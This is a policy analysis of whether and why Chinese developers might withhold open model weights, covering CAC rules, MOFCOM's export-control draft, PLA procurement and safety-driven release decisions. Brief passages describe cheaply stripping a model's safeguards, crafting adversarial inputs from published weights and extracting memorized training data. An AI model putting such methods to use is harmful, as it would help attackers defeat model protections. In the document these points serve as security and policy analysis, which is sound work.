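Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, offers a reason for this tolerance in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents organize against the Party, because officials are confident, probably with good reason, that they already control the Chinese internet. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience there has to pass identity checks and use platforms that the state watches. A dissident could use an uncensored model to write a thousand leaflets but would still have to post them somewhere, and the police can trace the account. Webster adds that if discontent ever became too widespread for the state to suppress, it would threaten the Party with or without AI.

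The controls he relies on are getting tighter. A CAC draft of 3 July 2026 would require internet services to keep verifying their users' account information (Mok 2026, *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*).

Webster's point about hardware is weaker. He notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of equipment, which a dissident is unlikely to own. But smaller models from the same companies run on an ordinary laptop and write fluent Chinese. This doesn't weaken his conclusion much, because text written on a laptop is as hard to distribute as text written in a data centre. It does suggest that a regulator worried about dissent would restrict the small models at least as urgently as the flagships. Exiles who want to write propaganda can use American models, so withholding Chinese weights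 would deny them very little.

Webster bases his view on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, not on official statements about dissidents. He doesn't claim that Beijing will always allow open weights, and he considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for restrictions. He also warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Xi said China must "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for security and controllability, and Webster concludes that the government has not settled how to balance these goals.

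### Open source in the draft AI laws

A general AI law could settle part of the question. China's cabinet announced in 2023 that it would work toward one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023), and in July 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up that work (Merits & Tree). China still had no such law as of September, according to Zhao.

In the meantime, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their own draft AI law in 2023 and a second version in April 2024. The second version would reduce the legal risk of open release. Someone who gave away components for AI development would bear no liability if they clearly explained the components' functions and risks. Liability for giving away a whole AI system could be reduced or removed if the provider's safety management met national standards.

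Zhu and colleagues also "advocate for an open future of AI", and argue that the existing exemptions have helped open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. Their article describes moves toward tighter oversight, including mandatory ethical review for some high-risk work.

These proposals show that favoring lighter duties for open developers is a respectable position among Chinese legal scholars, some of whom are close to the regulator. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led another group's draft, is also listed as a main drafter of the content standard. But none of the drafts is binding, and the Academy's model law would also create a "negative list" of AI activities that need a government permit. The list could cover developing a model as well as offering it to the public. Such a law might protect the publisher of an ordinary model but require the publisher of a very capable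 one to get a permit first.

### The signature of CAC pressure

Since the CAC's powers apply to services, its objections should disrupt a model's launch inside China, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. A chatbot built on the model might launch late in China, launch only abroad, be removed from Chinese app stores, or operate under a temporary restriction. US officials can check some of this using public information, because the CAC publishes lists of accepted filings and products already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

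If the agency followed only its written rules, a developer that failed the content tests could publish the weights abroad while its Chinese service was delayed. Informal pressure would more likely delay both the weights and the service. Neither the rules nor informal pressure would normally result in a model that Chinese customers can already buy but nobody can download. GLM-5.4 is roughly in that position, assuming that Z.ai's Chinese subscribers have the same access as its foreign ones, and so was Alibaba's most powerful Qwen 3.6 model earlier in 2026. Webster thinks Alibaba withheld the weights for commercial reasons.

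A developer's own safety rules could also separate the decision to launch a model from the decision to release its weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for its hosted service and its open weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A DeepSeek model could therefore be on sale in China for months before its weights appeared, without the CAC playing any part in the delay. MOFCOM's proposed export registration could also separate the two decisions, since it concerns sending technology abroad.

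The public lists are a better guide to new services than to new models. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, although DeepSeek replaced its flagship in those months. Companies can apparently put a new model behind an old service without any public record, so the absence of a new filing means little. An official could also approve a chatbot but privately ask the developer not to publish the weights, which the lists would not show. Small models might then help reveal why the weights were withheld. If the CAC were worried about political content, the developer would probably also stop publishing models small enough to run on a laptop, whereas a company protecting its revenue would have little reason to.

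## Export rules that treat model weights as a national asset

The CAC supervises AI services inside China, but the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is mainly responsible for deciding which technologies may leave the country. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM proposed its first rules written for large language models, jointly with the science ministry, in Announcement 48. If Beijing ever decides to keep a flagship model's weights in China as a national asset, it will probably use these rules. As drafted, though, they would let developers continue publishing even their largest models.

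### Manus and the travel curbs

Beijing's earlier interventions concerned companies and people. The Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened a review in January 2026, and in April the state planning agency ordered the purchase undone.

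The order showed that a company founded in China can't escape Chinese control by moving to Singapore. It is weaker evidence about China's policy on model weights, because Manus ran largely on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Meta was buying engineers, software and customers. A government could object to an American rival acquiring those and still be willing to let Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

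Beijing can also consistently restrict AI engineers' travel while still letting developers publish weights, because the engineers know how to build the next model and nobody can learn that from the weights alone. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to give up their passports. During the Manus review, according to the Financial Times, Beijing barred the company's two co-founders from leaving China.

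### The talks of mid-2026

At a roundtable in May 2026, legal scholars proposed controlling the models themselves. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written in July, calls their proposal unofficial. The scholars suggested several tiers of control, from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, which would rule out publishing their weights.

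Officials were soon discussing similar ideas with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters reported on 7 July that their meetings were about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The restrictions might have covered closed models as well as open ones. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), officials also considered limiting who could fund AI start-ups and making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak a company's proprietary model technology. Gradient Flow adds that MOFCOM led the talks, which had been going on since June.

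In the same month, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to block foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The scholars had met before that order, issued on 12 June, so the idea was already in circulation and Beijing was not necessarily copying Washington. The order may have made the idea more urgent.

A second report, published in the Financial Times on 21 July, was more specific about weights. According to OODA Loop, two people involved in the discussions said MOFCOM had raised the possibility of limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. The ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify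 the report, and it was unclear whether or when any of the curbs would take effect.

If MOFCOM had adopted the restrictions the Financial Times described, foreigners could have rented the best Chinese models but not downloaded them. The October draft is much milder. Either the ministry softened its plans over the summer or the leaks described the strictest options under discussion. Some evidence suggests it softened them. Two lawyers who took part in the drafting told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that the published version incorporated many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. The account's post, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), also says that drafting began in the first half of the year.

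### What the draft would restrict

Announcement 48 proposes additions to a catalogue of controlled technologies that China has kept since 2001. The catalogue has two parts, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the July 2025 version. The first lists technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances. The second, which is much longer, lists "restricted" technologies that require an export licence.

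Ministry review for an ordinary licence can take up to nine weeks. Under China's regulations on technology trade, the exporter first applies for permission to negotiate, which the ministry has 30 working days to grant or refuse. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies again, and the ministry has another 15 working days to decide. The procedure is designed for exports with a foreign buyer and a contract, neither of which exists when a developer uploads weights for anyone to download.

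The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official text of the notice. They include chip design and the fast connections that link chips in a large cluster. Agents built mainly for defence and other sensitive state uses would go into the prohibited part.

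A large model would become restricted by passing any one of three thresholds:

- Its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations of computing to train it.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities place it in the top ten in the world.

Yuyuan Tantian gives all three figures. The headline summary in Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions only the parameter count, because the count alone is enough to restrict a model.

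The computing threshold would probably catch few Chinese models for now. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A model that used 95 billion parameters per token, as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 does, would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, nearly twelve times as many as V3. Further training by trial and error adds operations, but it would have to add a great many for such models to reach the threshold.

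The figure of 10²⁶ operations has an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time, using the same figure. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The rule had applied only to closed models, so anyone could publish weights without asking the Commerce Department. The Chinese draft is stricter on publication, since publishing a restricted model would require a licence, even if that licence were easy to get.

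Size is easier to check than computing, and several recent models are above or near the limit. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, with 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion parameters, would be restricted if they were new. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would not be restricted on size. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash outperforms V4 Pro with a third of the parameters, so a developer might lose little by making smaller models to stay under the limit.

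A developer that did so could still be restricted under the top-ten test. This threshold, which DIGITIMES put in the headline of *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), comes closest to singling out frontier models, but it is also the hardest to apply. The result depends on who ranks the models, which tests they use, and whether two versions of one model count as one entry or two. It also depends on what foreign companies release. If American developers released ten models better than any Chinese model, the test would restrict no Chinese models, however dangerous they were.

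### Models trained on state data

Another part of the draft bases export rules on a model's training data, regardless of its size or ability. It would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider category that covers information that could directly endanger security, the economy or public health if it leaked.

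One reason a government might impose such a ban is that language models memorize some of their training text, and people who have the weights can try to extract it without anyone noticing. If a model were trained on the operating records of the national power grid, for example, they could find details that the model's owner never meant to publish.

Most flagship models are trained on web pages, books, code and purpose-written exercises, so the ban shouldn't normally affect them. But Chinese developers seldom disclose all their training data. If officials told a company that its model contained core data, outsiders couldn't check whether that was true, and the automatic licence for open releases wouldn't cover a model in the prohibited category.

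### The registration duty already in force

The catalogue entries are only proposals, and the public could comment on them until 15 November 2026. A separate part of Announcement 48 took effect on publication. Under that part, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register first on a MOFCOM website until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters judge for themselves whether a technology is listed, and the requirement also covers exports that were under way but incomplete on 16 October.

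The notice requires registration in four situations: when the exporter is transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent; when it is licensing technology in China for use abroad; when control of the technology's Chinese owner is passing to a foreign party; and in any other case that MOFCOM specifies. The third situation resembles Meta's purchase of Manus, and the fourth lets the ministry add almost any other.

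Publishing weights seems to fall under the second, since a licence such as MIT's permits anyone in the world to use them. But the form asks for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export, and a developer that gives weights away can't sensibly answer any of these questions.

Registration is much weaker than licensing. The notice lists no grounds on which MOFCOM could refuse a registration and sets no waiting period. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for exporting these technologies and to guard against risks. It will at least learn which companies are about to release what.

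On 22 October, six days after the notice, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration, as well as their open-source release and overseas licensing. The Chinese sentence doesn't mention a grant of rights, but English-language coverage made this sound like a permit. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". DeepSeek's models had been available abroad all along, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

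The report is only mildly good news for open weights. Neither company had confirmed it when Reuters asked, and it didn't name the models. DeepSeek issued a revised V4.1-Flash that month, which may have been the model it registered. That model has 552 billion parameters, far below the size threshold, and even the larger V4 Pro is under it. The registrations show that MOFCOM let two well-known developers carry on, but not how it would treat a model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

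### Which routes abroad need a licence

Once the catalogue takes effect, how a model leaves China will matter as much as the model itself. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, according to a ministry Q&A reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
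| API, website, app or online software using a restricted model | Not covered |
| Lightweight version of a restricted model on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
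| Model trained on core data | Export prohibited |

An automatic licence is mandatory, but the ministry intends to grant it almost as soon as the exporter files. MOFCOM's phrase for this means roughly "file and export", and its spokesperson said the measures would "basically" achieve it. MOFCOM promised that API access would stay outside the controls for restricted models, but gave no such assurance for prohibited ones.

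Oddly, the rules in the table make it easier to publish a restricted model's weights to the whole world than to supply them to one foreign customer. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a new restricted model on the servers of a bank in Singapore, which could take nine weeks and which the ministry could refuse. It would need only an automatic licence to publish the same weights, and the bank could then download them that afternoon, as could any army or intelligence service.

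This makes little sense as a way to keep weights out of foreign hands, but more if MOFCOM mainly wants to supervise commercial deals, in which a Chinese company might also hand over training methods, engineers' help or control of the business. The draft is also compatible with another explanation, that the ministry wanted to promise openness in public but expects to grant the automatic licence less readily when a model worries it.

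### Kimi K3 as a test case

Kimi K3 is exempt because Moonshot released it before the notice, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Suppose instead that Moonshot finished an identical model after the new catalogue took effect and wanted to publish the weights.

K3 would need a licence on size alone, whether or not its training passed 10²⁶ operations, since its 2.8 trillion parameters put it 40% over the limit. It would probably have needed one for its ability as well. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks when it came out, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

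Because Moonshot would be publishing the weights openly, it could then claim an automatic licence, which would arrive within days if MOFCOM kept its promise. Moonshot planned a gap between launching K3 and releasing its weights. The whole procedure might fit into a similar gap, so foreign observers might see no difference.

Moonshot could run into trouble if its training data were found to include core data, though that seems unlikely for a general-purpose model. K3's hacking ability could also cause problems. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. K3 did well enough in the British and American government tests for an official to argue that it contains the prohibited technology.

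That would be a strained interpretation. Almost any model that is good at programming can write malicious code if someone removes its safeguards. A ban that covered general-purpose models would therefore cover nearly every flagship, leaving hardly any large models for the automatic licence to apply to. MOFCOM more plausibly means specialized systems built or trained to produce malware. Still, developers would benefit if MOFCOM made this explicit in the final catalogue, and the two lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said they now wanted clearer operating guidance.

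So K3 would need a licence, and under the draft's terms it would get one. Moonshot would probably have to apply again for each improved version, because the new weights would not yet be public.

### A veto held in reserve

Sceptics worry that developers would have to apply for a licence at all, even an automatic one. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. On this view, the licence matters mainly because publication would, for the first time, depend on a government decision. An official could then stop a release by leaving an application unanswered, without having to find a legal basis or rely on an informal phone call.

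The catalogue has served this purpose before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, MOFCOM added personalized recommendation technology to the catalogue, which meant ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable. A spokesperson said the change wasn't aimed at any particular company.

Rare earths are another precedent. In April 2025, MOFCOM required licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. Approvals came so slowly that some foreign carmakers had to halt production within two months. MOFCOM had never promised to grant these licences as soon as exporters applied, but the episode shows that a licensing system can become a serious restriction without any change to its written rules.

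MOFCOM could also change the text. The spokesperson promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. In context, that meant removing outdated entries, but the ministries could as easily lower the size limit to 500 billion parameters or withdraw the automatic licence for open releases, and neither change would need a new law. Even Yuyuan Tantian's friendly post describes the system as a way to identify and cut off technology transfers that might endanger national security.

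### Routine management that favours openness

MOFCOM says that adjustments to the catalogue have been routine since 2001 and that this one doesn't target any country or company, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministry would presumably say this whatever its intentions, as it did in 2020, so its choices in the draft are better evidence. Officials who wanted to hold weights back had an easy way to do it in July, when they were discussing limits on foreign downloads. Three months later, they exempted everything already public and offered automatic licences for new releases.

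They also described those releases as something to encourage. MOFCOM's two reasons for the AI entries were to keep the technology safe and controllable and to support open source and sharing. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts similarly said that the list would prevent the loss of core technologies but that companies could still export restricted ones if they followed the rules.

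This agrees with Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July, which put openness first among its principles. The speech was partly advertising to an international audience, and Xi qualified his praise of open source. But Chinese officials tend to take their cue from the top leader, and it would be awkward for MOFCOM to shut down open releases a few months after he had praised them to foreign guests. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that month that Beijing was trying to balance competitive models, security risk and controllability.

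Another reason for Beijing to let weights go abroad is that foreigners who build on Chinese models come to depend on Chinese developers. MOFCOM promised extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A government may want as many countries as possible to use its models because it regards them as a national asset. It would then want to know who was exporting what and to be able to stop a release in an emergency, but it would seldom use that power.

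The two readings therefore differ more over how MOFCOM would behave under pressure than over the draft itself. The evidence favors the routine reading for an ordinary flagship model, because the exemptions are broad, the ministry listened to the companies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without visible trouble. The veto reading is more persuasive for a model that frightened senior officials, or during a serious confrontation with Washington, because the 2020 and 2025 precedents both come from such confrontations.

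If MOFCOM used its veto, foreigners might not find out. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but Announcement 48 does not provide for a public register of exports. If an application for an automatic licence went unanswered for three months, the developer would have good reason to keep quiet, and US officials would probably have to learn of it from people willing to speak to a reporter, as they did with the July talks.

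## Reserving models for military use

A MOFCOM veto would keep a model's weights inside China, but Chinese companies could still buy access to the model. If the developer had instead reserved the model for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or an intelligence service, those companies would get a weaker version or nothing. There is plenty of evidence that the PLA uses Chinese developers' models, but much less that it directs the developers, as it would have to do to prevent a release.

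### Why the PLA might want a model to itself

China's leaders made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* describes it as an effort to get the PLA and state-owned defence groups to work more closely with civilian companies and universities. The Pentagon wrote in its latest annual report on the Chinese military (covered by DefenseScoop, 2025) that language models could help the PLA with cyber operations, command decisions and influence campaigns, and that fusion gives the PLA a way to put private companies' AI breakthroughs into military systems.

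Developers would also find it hard to refuse a request to withhold a model. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep secret what they know about it, so a developer that withheld a model at an intelligence agency's request couldn't tell its customers why.

China already requires private companies to give the state early access to information that is useful for hacking. Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report newly discovered security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with the civilian intelligence service. A model good at finding flaws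 could supply many more of them, but if its weights are public, foreign software companies can use it to find and fix the flaws in their own code first. A military hacking unit would therefore have good reason to want exclusive access to such a model.

Published weights also let an adversary study a model for weaknesses. Someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to an image or a text will push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an API customer has to find them by trial and error, with the developer able to see the attempts. The same changes often work on retrained versions of the model. If the PLA built targeting software on a model that anyone can download, American researchers could prepare ways to mislead the software without seeing the PLA's copy.

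Some Chinese defence analysts share this worry. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites papers in which they warn that DeepSeek's openness could expose code, leak data and help adversaries manipulate the model. But the remedies it reports are verification, watermarks and stricter log-ins, which would not require DeepSeek to stop publishing its weights.

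### What the procurement records show

Cheung and Lau also searched the PLA's procurement website. Over about six months in 2025, they found dozens of documents in which the PLA sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts, and one of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware and IT firm eligible for classified work.

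Integrators like 100 Trust install and adapt other companies' models. 100 Trust had 266 employees, according to *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), and in February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents. If DeepSeek were building models to the PLA's orders, the PLA would have less need to buy them through integrators.

Other reviews of procurement records found a similar pattern. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry did not answer its questions. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers report that the three years of procurement documents they read included requests to deploy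 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. They describe the PLA as adopting models already on the market.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, which published a joint report on 20 November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of the military notices that the committees collected:

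| Date | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models to run and adapt on an office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and agent development on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
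| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyberattacks, including "intelligent penetration" |

A purchase notice shows only what the PLA hoped to get, and the committees didn't identify any real operation that relied on DeepSeek. The notices also suggest that open weights suit the PLA because a network with no internet connection can't reach DeepSeek's servers. To use the model there, the PLA needs its own copy, which it can download without asking the developer.

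PLA researchers' papers provide even less evidence about the developers. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praised DeepSeek's low energy use and proposed it for drones and electronic warfare. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, others at an artillery and air defence academy thought R1 was too large for small vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, although V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. V3 and R1 are the same size, so the comparison suggests that the academy's researchers had not discussed it with DeepSeek's engineers.

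The researchers behind all of this evidence could read only what the PLA had published, so they would have missed any secret agreement between the PLA and a developer. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so some members of Congress may have seen stronger evidence.

### What US officials allege

US officials have made claims about DeepSeek that go beyond the public documents. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Those records again concern use of DeepSeek's technology, but the official also said that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. That would be direct cooperation, but not an order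 to withhold anything. The official gave no details of these services, and DeepSeek did not comment.

A US government committee later approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). When asked about it, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security. Because diplomacy reportedly influenced the decision, policymakers can infer little from DeepSeek's absence from the list about the strength of the evidence against it.

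The public case against Alibaba is weaker than the label "Chinese military company" suggests. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of such companies on 8 June 2026, citing its affiliation with China's industry ministry (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*). The law behind the list explicitly counts affiliation with that ministry as contributing to China's defence industry, so the Pentagon didn't have to show that the PLA used Alibaba's Qwen models or directed the company.

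Alibaba sued two weeks later. It said that it had an independent board and no military certification or licence, and that every company operating in China must follow the ministry's rules. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). In October, a federal judge blocked a related ban on Pentagon business with firms that lobby for Alibaba, but the court has not yet decided whether the company stays on the list (Morningstar, *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*, 2026).

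In November 2025, the Financial Times reported a more specific accusation from a White House memo, that Alibaba had given the PLA customer data and technical help for operations against American targets. Alibaba called this completely false. Even if true, the accusation concerns data and services and would not explain why Alibaba withheld or published a model.

### The visits to Z.ai

The House committees' most interesting allegation concerns Z.ai, which they call by its former name, Zhipu. The company has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for allegedly advancing China's military modernization, which it denies. The committees reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence"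 that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August too, and published its weights two weeks later. According to the House committees, NIST judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. If a PLA hacking unit had a channel to Z.ai and wanted exclusive use of a Chinese model, few models would have suited it better. Perhaps the unit never asked, or Z.ai or someone more senior refused, or the unit was satisfied with a private version. Whatever the reason, Z.ai published the weights despite its suspected contact with the PLA.

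This is only one model, and the unit might act differently next time. Z.ai did withhold the weights of its next model, GLM-5.4, three months after the August visit. But it sells access to GLM-5.4 to ordinary programmers, including foreigners, so it has not reserved the model for the PLA.

### Use does not require withholding

The PLA can use a model without its developer's cooperation. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for Reuters and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies keep those models' weights private and refuse customers in China, and nobody suspects them of working for the PLA. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model without Meta's permission. Military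 use of a model therefore doesn't show that the military directs its developer.

Closing the weights would also inconvenience the PLA's suppliers. CSET counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, and 1,560 organizations won at least one. State-owned firms and defense research institutes made up eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners, but most other suppliers won only one contract. Today, any of these suppliers can download a leading model and start work immediately. If developers closed the weights, the PLA would have to arrange access for each supplier or rely on a few of them, and each extra copy of the secret weights would make a leak more likely.

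The PLA would also gain little by denying the United States a model months behind the best American ones. Losing access would matter more to countries with no leading developers of their own. Americans would mainly lose the chance to study the model for weaknesses, which is a real but limited loss.

For most purposes, the PLA could get what it needs by adapting a published model. A contractor would download the weights, train the model further on classified records and connect it to military sensors or command software. The PLA would keep this version private, while the original stayed public. Further training usually costs far less than building a model from scratch. The House committees estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

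A developer can publish its models' weights and also do military work. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and published the weights of two models that August. A Chinese developer could do the same, and US policymakers couldn't tell from its download page.

Announcement 48 makes a similar division, with a proposed export ban that covers agents built for defence but not ordinary general models. Moonshot could thus publish a general model under an automatic licence, but a defence contractor that used the model to build an air-defence agent could not export the agent. A Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times praised the draft for tying regulation to "end-use". The draft shows that Beijing has a way to protect a military application without closing the underlying model, but it governs exports and doesn't show what the PLA might ask of a developer in private.

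This division does not hold when the military wants an ability that the general model already has. A model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers needs little adaptation for use by a hacking unit, so there may be no separate military version to guard. The military explanation is most plausible for a model like that, especially if it is well ahead of every foreign model.

Suspicion can also become impossible to disprove. The House committees concluded that publishing weights is a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The CNAS (2026) report on Chinese AI, from another Washington think tank, warns that widespread adoption gives the Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing does anything. Both may be right, but an official who attributes every release to the state, and then attributes a halt in releases to the PLA, leaves Chinese developers no way to look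 like ordinary companies.

### Evidence that would point to the PLA

A contract directly between the PLA and the developer would be much better evidence than another tender won by an integrator, particularly if the contract were classified or the PLA had considered no other supplier. So would a tender for a version of a model that nobody outside the military can buy or download. A developer's clearance for classified work would also deserve attention, although clearance alone wouldn't show which models it covered.

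The military explanation would also become more likely if several of the people who trained a missing model moved to a defence institute, or stopped publishing and later co-authored papers with PLA researchers. Travel restrictions on staff would be weak evidence, because Beijing also uses them to protect commercial secrets.

US officials should also check whether Chinese companies can buy the model. A developer that withholds weights to make money will sell access at home, and MOFCOM's draft would allow those sales. If Chinese banks and software companies can't get the model, revenue and export control are poor explanations for withholding the weights. But a model delayed by a chip shortage would also be unavailable in China, so officials would need separate evidence that the developer had finished it, such as test results or accounts from employees. No Chinese flagship model is publicly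 known to be both finished and unavailable to Chinese companies.

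## Developers' own fear of dangerous capabilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. No Chinese developer has publicly kept a finished flagship model from most customers. Chinese developers have since come close to matching those skills, and they have mostly published the weights. But Z.ai delayed one release over safety in August, and MiniMax held back part of another in December, so safety is no longer only a theoretical explanation for a Chinese developer holding back a release.

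### The Mythos precedent

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking over the computer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it first gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

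The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, gave Mythos Preview expert-level hacking puzzles of a kind that no AI model could solve before April 2025. The model solved 73% of them, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's stated reason is fairly credible because acting on it cost the company sales. A developer that only wanted to protect its revenue would have kept the weights private but sold API access to everyone, whereas Anthropic denied most customers API access too. Scarcity also attracts publicity, and Anthropic may have been short of servers, but neither explains why it chose its first users for their role in defending software.

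Webster recounts that Anthropic later made a version with reduced capabilities for the public, but the US government still issued its June order against foreign access to the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

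An official in Beijing who knew only that Fable 5 was no longer available could not have told whether Anthropic had found something frightening or the US government had decided to keep a valuable technology at home. An American official would face the same problem if a Chinese model went missing. Anthropic restricted access in April and the government did so in June, but both were reacting to what this family of models could do.

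### Why published weights are a special risk

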